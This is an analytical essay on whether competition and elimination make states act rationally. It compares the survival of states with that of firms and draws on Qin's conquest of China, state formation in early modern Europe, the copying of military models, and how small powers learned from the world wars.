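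If fear kept states in good order, some should have become careless after 1945, when the threat of invasion faded. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's finding that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from worrying about invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to guard the frontier. This supports the idea that danger makes governments more disciplined, but Zaire became independent only in 1960, so it never had to defend itself in the more dangerous period before 1945. A better test would be whether, among states that existed both before and after 1945, the safest let their armies and tax systems decay the most.

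The threat can also return. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of staying out of military alliances and joined NATO. Neither had been attacked, and Ukraine had survived. Someone counting only state deaths would find no selection here, even though both governments changed a basic policy because of what happened to Ukraine.

Territorial contenders offer a harder test, because they have little legal protection and should feel the threat of elimination most. Lemke found that winning wars was not associated with longer survival. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in a note on Lemke's book, points out that losing wars did raise the risk of death. If so, selection would favor actors that avoid disaster over actors that win, which is closer to Waltz's idea of prudence than to Rendall's bold competitors. But contenders that win may also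 attract stronger enemies, so the pattern doesn't show that victory does nothing to help them survive.

The objection about hidden deterrence may therefore save the claim that competition affects how states behave. But like emulation, deterrence works only on governments that can recognize a danger and choose a helpful response. If most threatened states do this in time, elimination can't have produced that ability, because too few of the states that lacked it have died.

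## How states differ from competing firms

Firms go out of business far more often than states disappear, so if elimination can produce good judgment anywhere, it should have done so in markets. Waltz's argument therefore depends on how closely states resemble firms and on whether competition selects for rational behavior in firms.

### Deaths, births and replacements

Comparing states with firms in 2015, J. C. Sharman wrote that up to 90 percent of new firms die early. Official American figures show lower death rates. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports that 67.7 percent of new workplaces with employees last at least two years, 49.2 percent last five and 25.5 percent last fifteen. At the pre-1945 death rate of about 1 in 200 a year, a state had only a 2.5 percent chance of dying within five years, compared with about 51 percent for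 these workplaces.

The same figures imply that a workplace's yearly risk of closing falls from about 18 percent in its first two years to between 5 and 6 percent after its tenth. We would expect this pattern if competition removed the weakest early, or if the survivors learned their trade. We can't distinguish the two explanations from survival rates alone.

The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) shows about 1.28 million workplaces opening and 1.21 million closing for good in the year to June 2025, out of roughly 9.5 million. That is a death rate of about 13 percent, but it includes branches closed by firms that survive, such as a coffee chain that shuts one shop. For whole firms, the Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024) gives 519,559 new employers in 2022. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation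 Group, put new firms at 8.9 percent of all firms in 2021. Somewhat fewer firms probably died than were founded, since the number of small employers has grown every year since 2011. Some of those deaths were mergers or retirements, which are not evidence of bad management.

Firms also die at a steadier rate than states. Between 2016 and mid-2025, 2.5 to 3.6 percent of American workplaces closed for good each quarter, except in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic pushed the figure to 4 percent. Rendall describes long periods when few states died, interrupted by waves of deaths around the Franco-Prussian War and the world wars. Luck therefore matters more for states. A shop that opens in a bad year competes with others that opened in better ones, and the differences average out over decades, but a state's survival may depend on its location in 1940.

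States and firms differ less in how many competitors each one faces than in their total numbers. The United States has about 6.4 million firms with employees and the world has about 200 states, but a bakery competes with the few other bakeries nearby, and most states have to worry about only a few other states.

States and firms differ more in how new ones enter. Edith Penrose argued that severe selection requires a constant surplus of newcomers. American markets come fairly close to this, although the Congressional Research Service found that the share of workplaces that were new fell from 15.1 percent in 1978 to 11.6 percent in 2022. The number of states grew by about two a year between 1945 and 2014, mostly because empires broke up. Zambia, for example, was not founded to conduct foreign policy better than its neighbors.

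When a bakery closes, its customers move to the remaining bakeries they prefer, but when a state ceases to exist, its land usually goes to a nearby military power. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and by 1945 had lost both Korea and control of its own foreign policy, so it is hard to say that Korea's government had been replaced by a more sensible one.

Plentiful entry has a drawback, however, because new firms bring new mistakes. In a hypothetical market, ten firms open every year, five sensible and five foolish. Each year, a sensible firm has a 5 percent chance of closing and a foolish one has a 15 percent chance. The number of each type levels off when closings equal openings, at 100 sensible firms (5/0.05) and about 33 foolish ones (5/0.15). A quarter of the firms are then foolish, and that share stays the same however long the market runs. For selection to do better, newcomers must copy the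 survivors, as they did in the earlier calculation of how fast selection works, or the sensible firms must grow.

### Profit, feedback and reorganization

A firm that keeps losing money eventually can't pay its staff or suppliers, whether or not its owner cares about profit. States have no measure of success comparable to profit. A government can lose influence while its citizens grow richer, or gain territory that costs more to hold than it yields, and historians will disagree about whether it succeeded.

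Rendall gives a partial answer with an analogy to baseball. Even if team A usually beats team B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, one of them still has the best chance of winning the most games over the season. In the same way, he argues, one state can be fitter than another overall even though influence depends on particular relationships. But an overall ranking makes sense in baseball because the league fixes the schedule and counts every win equally. Great powers have no such schedule, so a state's overall fitness depends on which rivals it meets and which of those meetings matter.

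Profit isn't a perfect measure of success for firms either. Rendall notes that a successful firm will often give up profit if doing so hurts its rivals more than itself. But the firm can do this only while its cash lasts, and a government faces no such limit.

A bakery can see within a week how a new recipe affects sales, but a general staff may wait thirty years for a war that tests a new doctrine, and by then the officers who wrote it have retired. Governments get some quicker feedback from exercises, small crises and the interest rate on their debt. This feedback helps them spot a badly trained brigade or an unaffordable budget, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an ally will fight.

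Firms can reorganize more easily than states in some ways, but not in all. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, a rival can buy the firm, and a bankruptcy court can let it keep trading under new terms. States can't sell themselves to better managers, and the occupations that remade Germany and Japan followed catastrophic wars. But a democracy can replace its government every few years without a crisis. Voters may, however, dismiss a government over prices or schools and bring in one with worse judgment about foreign affairs.

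### Whether markets make firms efficient

Firms making the same product differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that competition doesn't reliably eliminate badly run ones. In Syverson's survey of the research, a plant more productive than 90 percent of its industry makes, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one more productive than only 10 percent. The average is for narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. Syverson (2012), in *Research Summary*, gives saw blades as an example of such an industry and adds that researchers have found even larger gaps in other sectors and countries. The gaps also persist, so they don't merely reflect which plants had a bad year.

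These figures use total factor productivity, which compares output with labor, equipment and materials combined. Output per unit of labor varies even more, partly because some plants have better machines. Conversable Economist's *the dispersion of high and low productivity firms within an industry* (2019) reports a gap of about four to one between the same two ranks in manufacturing in 1977. It also describes newer data in which workplaces at the 75th percentile are about 2.4 times as productive as those well below them in the same industry, so forty years of competition had evidently not closed the gap.

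A less productive plant may still be run rationally. Its owner may have bought old equipment cheaply, or may reasonably keep it running until it wears out. Productivity is also hard to measure because researchers often know a plant's revenue but not how many units it sold, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient.

In a 2008 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. They had data on physical quantities as well as revenue, so they could separate a plant's efficiency from demand for its products. Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Efficient plants also tended to charge less, so studies based on revenue had understated how much efficiency helps.

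The market was therefore selecting for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. Concrete hardens before a truck can carry it very far, so an inefficient plant can keep its customers if it has no rival nearby, much as terrain can protect a state.

In a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured how well 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were managed. Their interviewers telephoned managers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as whether it tracked its performance and how it dealt with underperforming workers. The managers didn't know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how the firms were performing. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet every country had some very badly managed firms. These were more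 common where competition was weak and among family firms that passed control to the eldest son, as many states did for centuries.

These correlations don't show whether good management makes firms successful, because successful firms might have more time and money to spend on management. To find out, Bloom and other colleagues ran an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms that owned 28 plants between them. They gave randomly chosen firms five months of free consulting and gave the others only a one-month diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that got the full consulting rose by 17 percent in the first year.

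The practices were ordinary, such as recording defects and tracking yarn. Many owners had not heard of them or doubted they would be profitable. Better-run firms had not driven these owners out of business, partly because owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm could grow only as large as the available relatives could supervise. Seventeen firms is a small sample, but the random assignment makes it much more likely that better management caused the gain.

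The researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began and published the results in 2020. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still ahead of the plants that had received only the diagnosis. The practices had often spread to other plants in the same firm, but hardly at all to the other firms in the study. This gives little reason to expect quick emulation among states, since a textile owner has a simpler practice to copy than a government does, and a clearer measure of whether it raises profits.

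### Firms that don't maximize profit

Some firms deliberately do not maximize profit. In a worker-managed firm, the workers run the business and share its income, so they have reason to care about income per member. The economist Benjamin Ward showed in 1958 that such a firm can make different decisions from a conventional one. Suppose ten members share $600,000 a year, or $60,000 each, and an eleventh would add $50,000 to the total. A conventional owner paying the going wage of $40,000 would hire the extra worker and gain $10,000. The members would not admit another equal partner, because each share would fall to about $59,100.

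Worker-owned plywood mills competed with conventional ones in the American Pacific Northwest for decades from the 1920s, although worker-owned firms should be at a disadvantage if competition punishes every departure from maximum profit. Ben Craig and John Pencavel found in 1992 that when prices fell, the worker-owned mills tended to cut pay, while conventional mills cut jobs. Using social security records from Uruguay, Gabriel Burdín reported in 2014 that worker-managed firms were less likely to close than conventional ones.

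The members of worker-managed firms can still be rational, because they want steady jobs as well as income and their firms serve both aims. These firms are evidence against the idea that competition imposes a single goal. Realists apply that idea to states when they say that anarchy forces them to put security first. The firms are weaker evidence about how worker management would do if it became common, because people start few of them and those few may be unusually well suited to it. By Rendall's standard of influence, worker-managed firms resemble Sweden, since they survive without doing much to shape the market.

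### Which differences damage the argument

Waltz responded to the rarity of state death by comparing great powers to the few large firms of an oligopoly, which seldom die but do rise and fall. The July edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) supports his description of large firms. In each quarter of 2025, closures of firms with fewer than 50 workers eliminated between 2.5 and 2.7 percent of the jobs in that group. Among firms with 250 or more workers, the quarterly figure rounded to zero, and closures eliminated about 18,000 of roughly 75 million jobs over the whole year.

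Large firms that stayed open cut about 7.2 million jobs and added about 7.3 million across the four quarters combined. The figures slightly understate closures of large firms, because the bureau assigns some of a closing firm's losses to the smaller size groups and because a failing firm often sheds most of its staff before it shuts. Even so, large firms plainly grow and shrink a great deal without closing.

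Waltz's argument therefore doesn't fail just because states rarely die or because there are few great powers. But the oligopoly reply holds only if good judgment leads to growth. A better-run airline can take passengers from its rivals and add routes, so a larger share of the industry uses its methods. A well-governed state can't expand into its neighbors' territory this way, and it has had few ways to absorb them since conquest became rare. Its relative power depends largely on its population and economic growth. The United States overtook Britain mainly because it settled and industrialized a continent, and wiser British diplomacy could have done little to prevent that. This kind of rise and fall may favor states with good economic institutions without changing foreign policy much.

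Bloom and Van Reenen found more bad management where competition was weak, as it often is in an oligopoly of a few large, protected firms. Waltz had conceded that selection works less well in such markets. If firms can stay badly run for years despite regular accounts and impatient creditors, great powers should be able to do so for longer, because they have no common measure of performance and are not tested often.

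A realist could answer that states may need fewer lessons than firms, because fear of invasion focuses a government's attention more than fear of a bad year focuses a mill owner's. The Indian experiment suggests that fear can only help so much, since many of the owners wanted to make money but didn't know which practices would help, and they wouldn't have learned this by being more afraid.

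## Ancient China and early modern Europe, where many states were conquered

Conquest threatened states more in some earlier periods than it has since 1816. According to Works in Progress' *From the vault*, the average state with at least one city lasted less than a century in European records from the Middle Ages to 1850. That implies a death rate of at least 1 in 100 a year, about twice the rate between 1816 and 1945, so elimination could have worked about twice as fast. If elimination ever left mostly sensible states, it should have done so in periods like this.

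### How Qin conquered its rivals

China's Warring States period, one of Waltz's examples, ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin finished conquering the others. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Victoria Tin-bor Hui asks why competition produced a single empire in China but not in Europe.

For about three centuries, China looked much as Waltz would expect. Five states, starting with Chu in the seventh century BC, tried to dominate the rest, and each failed because others combined against it or because it overreached. By the mid-fourth century BC, China had seven major states (Qin, Chu, Qi, Yan, Han, Wei and Zhao) and some smaller ones. Qin, on the western edge, was weaker than other great powers and had recently lost land to Wei.

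In 356 BC, Qin began reforms that it borrowed largely from its rivals, especially Wei, but carried further. It removed the nobility from government and divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that officials could reach individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed him heavily. By one estimate, the burden was nearly two thirds of a household's output, though Hui cautions that historians have not studied the total systematically. Qin also introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land, honors and servants by winning, and faced torture or death for deserting or losing.

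Qin then became much more aggressive. From 656 to 357 BC, it started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those it started.

By Hui's account, the other six states together could have matched Qin until about 257 BC, when Qin held roughly half the system's territory. But Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. The six often attacked one another instead, in 27 of the 95 wars. They had some reason to, since Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288 BC. When Qin was preparing to invade Chu in 279 BC, it asked Zhao for peace to protect its rear. Zhao agreed, and fought Qin only after Qin attacked it in 262 BC.

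Even sensible governments can fail to form an alliance. Suppose that stopping Qin is worth 10 to each of the six states, that each state loses 2 by joining an alliance against it, and that each member raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A government that joins gains 1 on average and loses 2, so it does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If all six joined, each would gain 6 on average and still lose only 2. In a case like this, conquest can destroy states whose governments calculated correctly.

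### Whether Qin won by judgment, organization or ruthlessness

Some of the rivals' decisions were plainly bad. In 312 BC, the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allied. Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about 0.3 miles) to break the alliance, then handed over only six. Furious, the king launched two poorly planned attacks and lost 600 *li* of his own land and two cities. Half a century later, Zhao held off a Qin invasion for two years, until Qin bribed high officials in Zhao to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat. These stories come largely from histories compiled under the Han dynasty, which replaced Qin and had little reason to flatter it, so some of them may be exaggerated.

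Even if the stories are accurate, the penalty for bad judgment was slow and uneven. Chu survived for 89 years after its king was tricked. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, then Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan, and finally Qi in 221 BC. This order matches distance from Qin better than it matches good judgment, since Yan and Qi were the farthest away. Qi had retreated into isolation after an alliance crushed it in 284 BC, yet it lasted longer than all the others.

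Qin's judgment was often good. It took nearby land first, used it as a base for further advances, and frequently attacked neighbors who were already fighting someone else. That may help explain why it won 92 percent of the wars it started but only three of the five in which it was attacked. If Qin had won through organization alone, it should have done about as well in both kinds of war, although five wars are too few to prove much.

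Hui considers the reforms the most important cause, but thinks Qin probably would not have won without deceit and mass killing. By slaughtering defeated armies, Qin kept its rivals from rebuilding and from learning. All six rivals had adopted parts of the same reforms while Qin was rising. But by 284 BC, when Qin was unmistakably the main threat and they had the strongest reason to reform, all except Zhao had been beaten too badly to catch up.

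Because only one of the seven states won, nobody can measure how much each advantage contributed. Qin's conduct after its victory is more informative. The king, now the First Emperor, sent armies to several frontiers at once, and his demands for taxes, soldiers and forced labor left people with little to lose by rebelling. The dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, fifteen years after it had unified China. Qin's centralized administration outlasted the government that had used it disastrously, and helped the Han dynasty rebuild the empire.

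### How war built European states

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". According to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), Tilly thought war pushed rulers to extract more from their subjects. Medieval kings had left much of their defense to vassals, who collected revenue for themselves in return. As war grew more expensive, rulers increasingly bypassed these local elites, and the resources they gained helped them take more land, which supplied further resources. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

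Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, describes why military costs rose. By some calculations, equipping one knight took the labor of 500 commoners. Each foot soldier cost far less, but armies needed so many that total spending increased. Siege guns then forced rulers to build more elaborate and expensive fortresses.

But Spruyt doubts that war explains everything. Norman and French kings had built effective administrations by the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology. Spruyt also disputes Tilly's comparison of early states to protection rackets, in which kings displaced lesser lords because they sold protection most efficiently. He argues that if subjects had cared only about protection, many warlords should have been able to replace weak kings, but this seldom happened.

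Spruyt's own explanation starts with trade, which enriched towns and weakened the feudal order, and territorial states, city-states and leagues of cities emerged as alternatives to that order. Kings appealed to merchants by standardizing coins, weights and measures and by putting laws in writing. Wikisum's *Kahler*, a set of notes on a 1999 essay by Kahler, lists the other advantages that Spruyt attributes to territorial states. They were better at mobilizing for war, they preferred to deal with states organized like themselves, and their success led others to copy them and drew people away from less successful rivals.

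The leagues' weakness was that they could not compel their members. Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) gives two examples. When the Hanseatic League fought Denmark in 1360, it could not make all of its northern trading cities take part. At Döffingen in 1388, the Swabian League needed the consent of some forty commissioners to maneuver its army, and it lost to a smaller force.

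The preference for similar partners is a different kind of advantage, since even a well-run league could lose business if kings didn't want to negotiate with it. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, go further and model the system of territorial states as a cartel. By recognizing one another's borders, rulers reduce the competition for subjects and can keep taxes high. To the extent that this is right, territorial states prevailed partly by limiting the competition that was supposed to discipline them.

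### The survival of small states

If war favored states with large populations and tax bases, small ones should have disappeared as armies grew. Abramson tested this with a map of European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax, was free of foreign military occupation and did not share a ruler with another territory. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to about 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than present-day Malta.

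Abramson also found that small states lasted longer than large ones. Among states that had survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship did not change noticeably as guns and fortresses spread.

His explanation is that rich towns could hire soldiers and resist kings, so small states multiplied where towns grew. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. To check that towns caused this fragmentation, and not the reverse, he used changes in how well the local climate suited wheat, which affected how many townspeople an area could feed. Doubling the urban population of a 10,000-square-kilometer area added about 0.4 to 0.9 states.

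Abramson's count includes many states that existed because of family arrangements. For example, the sons of a count of Nassau divided his land in two in 1255, and one half split into three after 1303. Small states created this way raise the total even though they had not defeated any other state.

Cederman and colleagues answered Abramson by combining his map with a list of 346 wars between states. They counted 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a net decline of only 18 percent. Most states were still small, but a few large ones held more and more of the land, so the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

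They also found that size had opposite effects on survival in war and peace. Their estimates imply that being at war multiplied the risk of death by about seven for a state of 1,000 square kilometers, but did not raise the risk for states larger than about 70,000 square kilometers. In peacetime, larger states were more likely to disappear. Many states ended for reasons unrelated to fighting, such as dynastic unions, and these deaths had hidden the danger that war posed to small states.

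War therefore selected for size, as Tilly thought, though much more slowly than his counts suggest. But states grew for many reasons besides good policy. Prussia grew mainly by war after the mid-seventeenth century, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and 1790, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early territory through marriage, which could bring land even to a foolish heir.

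European competition did not reliably select for good organization either. Hui describes how France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. These measures helped them fight the next campaign but left less revenue for later ones. Rivalry spread the measures from France to other states. They were hard to undo, because a king reclaiming offices had to compensate the buyers. France and the Habsburgs could remain badly organized for generations because their main rivals were badly organized too.

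This changed after the French Revolution, when France introduced universal conscription and reformed its taxes. By 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating Europe, but he still depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops he gathered against Russia in 1812. Qin had reportedly raised as many troops against Chu from its own people, although all the Warring States together had perhaps 20 million inhabitants, while France had about 25 million.

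### European armies overseas

If centuries of fighting had made European states exceptionally effective, they should have defeated states elsewhere. Many historians have thought they did, a view that Kinkel (2019), reviewing J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, summarizes as the "military revolution" thesis. According to this thesis, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to field larger, better-trained armies and to build bureaucracies to manage them.

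Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to the summary in the catalog of Japan's National Diet Library, he attributes their expansion to deference toward strong states in Asia and Africa, disease in the Americas, and control of the seas that they won largely by default. The New York Journal of Books' review of his *Empires of the Weak* notes that Pizarro had only 170 men when he conquered the Incas, and that the conquistadors relied on local allies as well as disease. In Africa, Europeans mostly stayed at border posts and bought slaves from local chiefs. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* notes that the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese were building vast land empires during the same period.

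This is strong evidence against the idea that European competition had produced uniquely capable states. It is weaker evidence that war had no selective effect, because the Ottomans and Mughals had also built their empires by fighting. Europeans also fought thousands of miles from home, usually with small forces, so their record overseas understates what their armies could do in Europe. In the nineteenth century, they did destroy many states in Africa and Asia.

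### Selecting organization without selecting judgment

The periods most favorable to the selection argument support it better for how states were organized than for how well they chose policies. One reason is that organization lasts longer than good judgment, since even an incompetent ruler can inherit his predecessor's tax system. Suppose a state fights one war every ten years and has an even chance of winning each. A tax system that raises the chance to 60 percent adds an average of one victory per century. A gifted ruler who reigns for twenty years affects only two of the century's ten wars, so he would have to turn both into certain victories to add as much.

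Organization is also easier to copy than decisions are. Qin could copy how Wei raised an army without copying Wei's choices of whom to attack, which had led Wei to two decisive defeats. European governments similarly copied Prussia's military staff in the nineteenth century. A decision such as whether to trust an ally depends so much on the circumstances that the next government can seldom reuse it.

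Better organization might also improve judgment. Hui argues that governments which appoint officials on merit develop cleverer strategies than aristocratic ones, and that good ideas were less likely to be adopted where people bought their offices. Qin's strategist Li Si, for instance, warned his king that a slow conquest would give the other states time to recover and form another alliance. But Qin's officials did not prevent the First Emperor's ruinous campaigns, and Napoleon, who rose to power through promotion by merit, still invaded Russia. Able officials may do more to carry out a ruler's decisions than to correct them when he alone decides on war.

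Better organization can even make bad judgment more damaging. A feudal vassal normally owed his king forty days of military service a year, which limited how far a foolish king could march. Napoleon's better-organized state gave him the means to reach Moscow.

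## Whether states copy what works and learn from defeat

Conquest selected for organization more than for judgment, so governments that choose policies well must mostly have acquired that ability in some other way, perhaps by copying successful rivals or learning from their own failures. J. C. Sharman doubts that learning has shaped states any more than elimination has.

### What learning requires

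Sharman gives five conditions for learning reliably from experience. An organization needs frequent feedback, an environment that changes slowly enough for old lessons to stay true, and results simple enough for people to tell why something worked. Its leaders also need an incentive to find out what works and the ability to carry out reforms. Sharman argues that states meet none of these conditions when they prepare for war.

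An army may wait decades for a war that tests its doctrine. That war's result also depends on allies, weather and luck, and by the next war weapons have changed. Firms can get feedback more often by risking small failures, for example by testing a product in one city. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that managers can do this more easily than statesmen who face threats to national security. *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and their Militaries* (2019) argues that chance plays a larger part in the evolution of the international system than in other policy domains, which would make it harder to learn from any one war.

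Van Evera (2002), in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*, accepts Waltz's claim that the international system socializes states, but thinks it often does so slowly because officials protect their jobs and policies by punishing people who evaluate them. Before the First World War, Admiral Tirpitz silenced German naval officers who questioned his strategy. In the 1940s and 1950s, the American government purged diplomats who had accurately reported how weak and corrupt Chiang Kai-shek's government in China was. As a result, many of the leading American experts on Asia were no longer in government when it needed advice about Vietnam. Van Evera notes that private companies avoid this problem by hiring outside consultants, who can say what employees won't.

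Even officials who see a problem may not act on it. The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq foresaw trouble after the fighting, according to an officer quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*. But they had learned to think of war as combat, and none of them would argue for taking resources away from a battle that hadn't started.

Still, Sharman goes too far in saying that states meet none of the conditions. An army fighting a long war gets feedback on its tactics every day, even if its government gets very little on whether the war was a good idea. States can also study other states' wars. If six great powers each fight a major war every thirty years, and each war involves two of them, an attentive general staff can study one every ten years on average.

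### Copying the winner

Barry Posen argued in 1993 that military competition led France and Prussia to copy each other's mass armies. A mass army's great advantage was that it could replace its losses and keep fighting, but this required recruits who would fight without constant supervision. Governments therefore had a military reason to teach ordinary people to read and to love their country. Prussia reformed its army after Napoleon crushed it in 1806. When Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71, the French adopted universal conscription and put more patriotism into their schools.

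Since France and Prussia were neighbors with similar problems, they might have reformed in similar ways without copying. South American armies between about 1870 and 1930, which João Resende-Santos studied, provide a better test. South American countries had mostly looked to France for military models. After 1871 several turned to Germany, although they had not fought in the Franco-Prussian War, which made the German army famous.

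Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 to retrain its army. Argentina, which came close to war with Chile over their border in the 1890s, opened a war academy with German instructors in 1900 and introduced conscription the next year. Brazil faced less danger and reformed later and less thoroughly. Resende-Santos concludes that the most threatened states copied soonest and most fully, as Waltz's theory implies. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia when it hired Körner, so its reforms were not a response to defeat.

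States were less impressive in choosing which army to copy. Peru invited French instructors in 1896, a quarter of a century after France's defeat by Germany, when a neighboring country already had a German-trained army. Brazil had sent officers to train in Germany before 1914, but after Germany lost the First World War it switched to the latest winner and brought in a French mission, which stayed for two decades. France had won with the help of a naval blockade, the British Empire and the United States, advantages that French instructors could not give Brazil. Germany defeated the French army in 1940, the year the mission ended.

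A state may also understand an innovation but be unable to use it. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organization must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization, so few navies have operated them well. Britain pioneered the carrier, but between the world wars its admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies went further in making them a striking force. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet long-established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because, Horowitz argues, groups with settled ways of fighting find it hardest to reorganize.

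Under Horowitz's theory, a state that doesn't copy others isn't necessarily foolish. A country that can't afford aircraft carriers may do better with submarines or a powerful ally.

### Copying for prestige

Chile's army also adopted the spiked Prussian helmet, which had not helped win the Battle of Sedan. Britain and the United States were under much less pressure and, as Waltz noted, had not copied the Prussian staff system. They could safely do without what made Prussia effective, but they still copied the helmet, which looked impressive. British infantrymen got a spiked dress helmet in 1878, and American infantrymen got one in 1881.

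Prestige can influence which weapons states buy. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argued in 1996 that developing countries buy highly visible weapons, such as supersonic fighters, partly because people expect a modern state to have them, much as they expect it to have a flag. Their statistical analysis gave this some support.

In the 1900s Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts, among the most powerful battleships in the world, from British yards. Argentina and Chile then ordered their own. In November 1910, soon after the Brazilian ships arrived, their crews mutinied over flogging and aimed the guns at Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had bought the ships without changing the navy that would run them. Brazil surely wanted more than prestige, since a dreadnought could frighten a neighbor, and the Argentine and Chilean orders were a fairly sensible response.

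Ireland is a clearer case of a state copying a military model that didn't suit its circumstances. Irish guerrillas had fought the British to a truce by 1921. Theo Farrell found that the new state then organized a conventional army along British lines, although it had far too little money and equipment for one and guerrilla warfare was a more promising defense against a large invader. Irish officers wanted theirs to be a proper army, and the British army was the model they knew best.

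These cases are compatible with the evidence from South America, because a threatened army can copy both conscription and helmets. But they mean that growing similarity among armies proves little about judgment. A historian would have to check whether the army that copied a practice had the problem the practice solved.

### What small powers learned from the world wars

Governments also draw lessons from their own wars, but realists would expect present danger to outweigh those memories. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, tested this expectation on small powers in the twentieth century. A small power can ally with a great power, which may protect it or drag it into a war, or it can stay neutral and hope to be left alone. According to balance-of-threat theory, the leading realist account of alliances, the choice should depend on how much danger the state faces. Reiter proposed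 instead that it depends on the state's experience in the last world war, with states repeating a policy that worked and abandoning one that failed.

Reiter counted neutrality as a failure if another state invaded. To judge alliances, he compared the population a state lost in the war with the population it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he admits is crude. His measures of threat drew on military spending figures. He counted a state that wanted an alliance as choosing one, even if it couldn't find a willing great power. Because a country's alliances change little from year to year, he sampled the record at intervals to avoid counting the same decision repeatedly.

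In Reiter's model, experience in the previous world war very strongly predicted peacetime alliance choices. The level of threat had only marginal effects, and more threatened states may even have been less inclined to ally, the opposite of what realists expect. The seven other terms together improved the model's fit by somewhat more than chance would be likely to, so experience was not the only predictor.

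In his later book, *Crucible of Beliefs*, Reiter asks why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. All six had tried to stay out of the Second World War. Germany invaded the first three in 1940, and the other three escaped invasion.

Geography alone can't explain why the Netherlands stayed neutral after escaping the First World War but joined an alliance after suffering in the Second. This matters because geography could otherwise explain both the invasions and the alliances, since well-placed countries could safely stay neutral before, during and after a war. The rise of Soviet power could also explain the Dutch change, which is why the larger sample matters. Belgium fits the theory at first, because it gave up neutrality after the German invasion of 1914 and allied with France in 1920. But it broke the alliance in 1936, primarily for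 domestic political reasons, and Reiter counts this as a failure for his theory.

The results show fairly clearly that governments change course after failure and keep their policies after success. But this may improve their choices only slightly. Suppose one policy works in 60 percent of wars and another in 40 percent, and a state switches after every failure and never after a success. In the long run it will use the better policy 60 percent of the time and succeed in 52 percent of wars (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Choosing by coin toss would give 50 percent, and always choosing the better policy would give 60. If the policies work 90 percent and 10 percent of the time, the same rule succeeds in 82 percent of wars. States that learn this way should therefore avoid disastrous policies fairly well but have trouble telling a good policy from a mediocre one.

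### Changed beliefs and better beliefs

People often use "learning" to mean improvement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished five uses of the word in research on foreign policy, some of them incompatible. Levy defines learning as a change in beliefs that comes from interpreting experience, whether or not the new beliefs are more accurate. He includes wrong lessons because they also change policies, and he wants to explain why policies change.

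Waltz's argument, however, depends on this difference, because competition makes states more rational only if their new beliefs are better on average. Levy's own examples offer little evidence that they are. After Britain seized neutral Denmark's fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, fear of a similar attack influenced German decisions for a century. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and later leaders concluded that giving way to aggressors invites more aggression. Harry Truman invoked Munich over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam and George H. W. Bush over Kuwait. Bush's war expelled Iraq from Kuwait within months, but Eden's attack on Egypt collapsed under American pressure.

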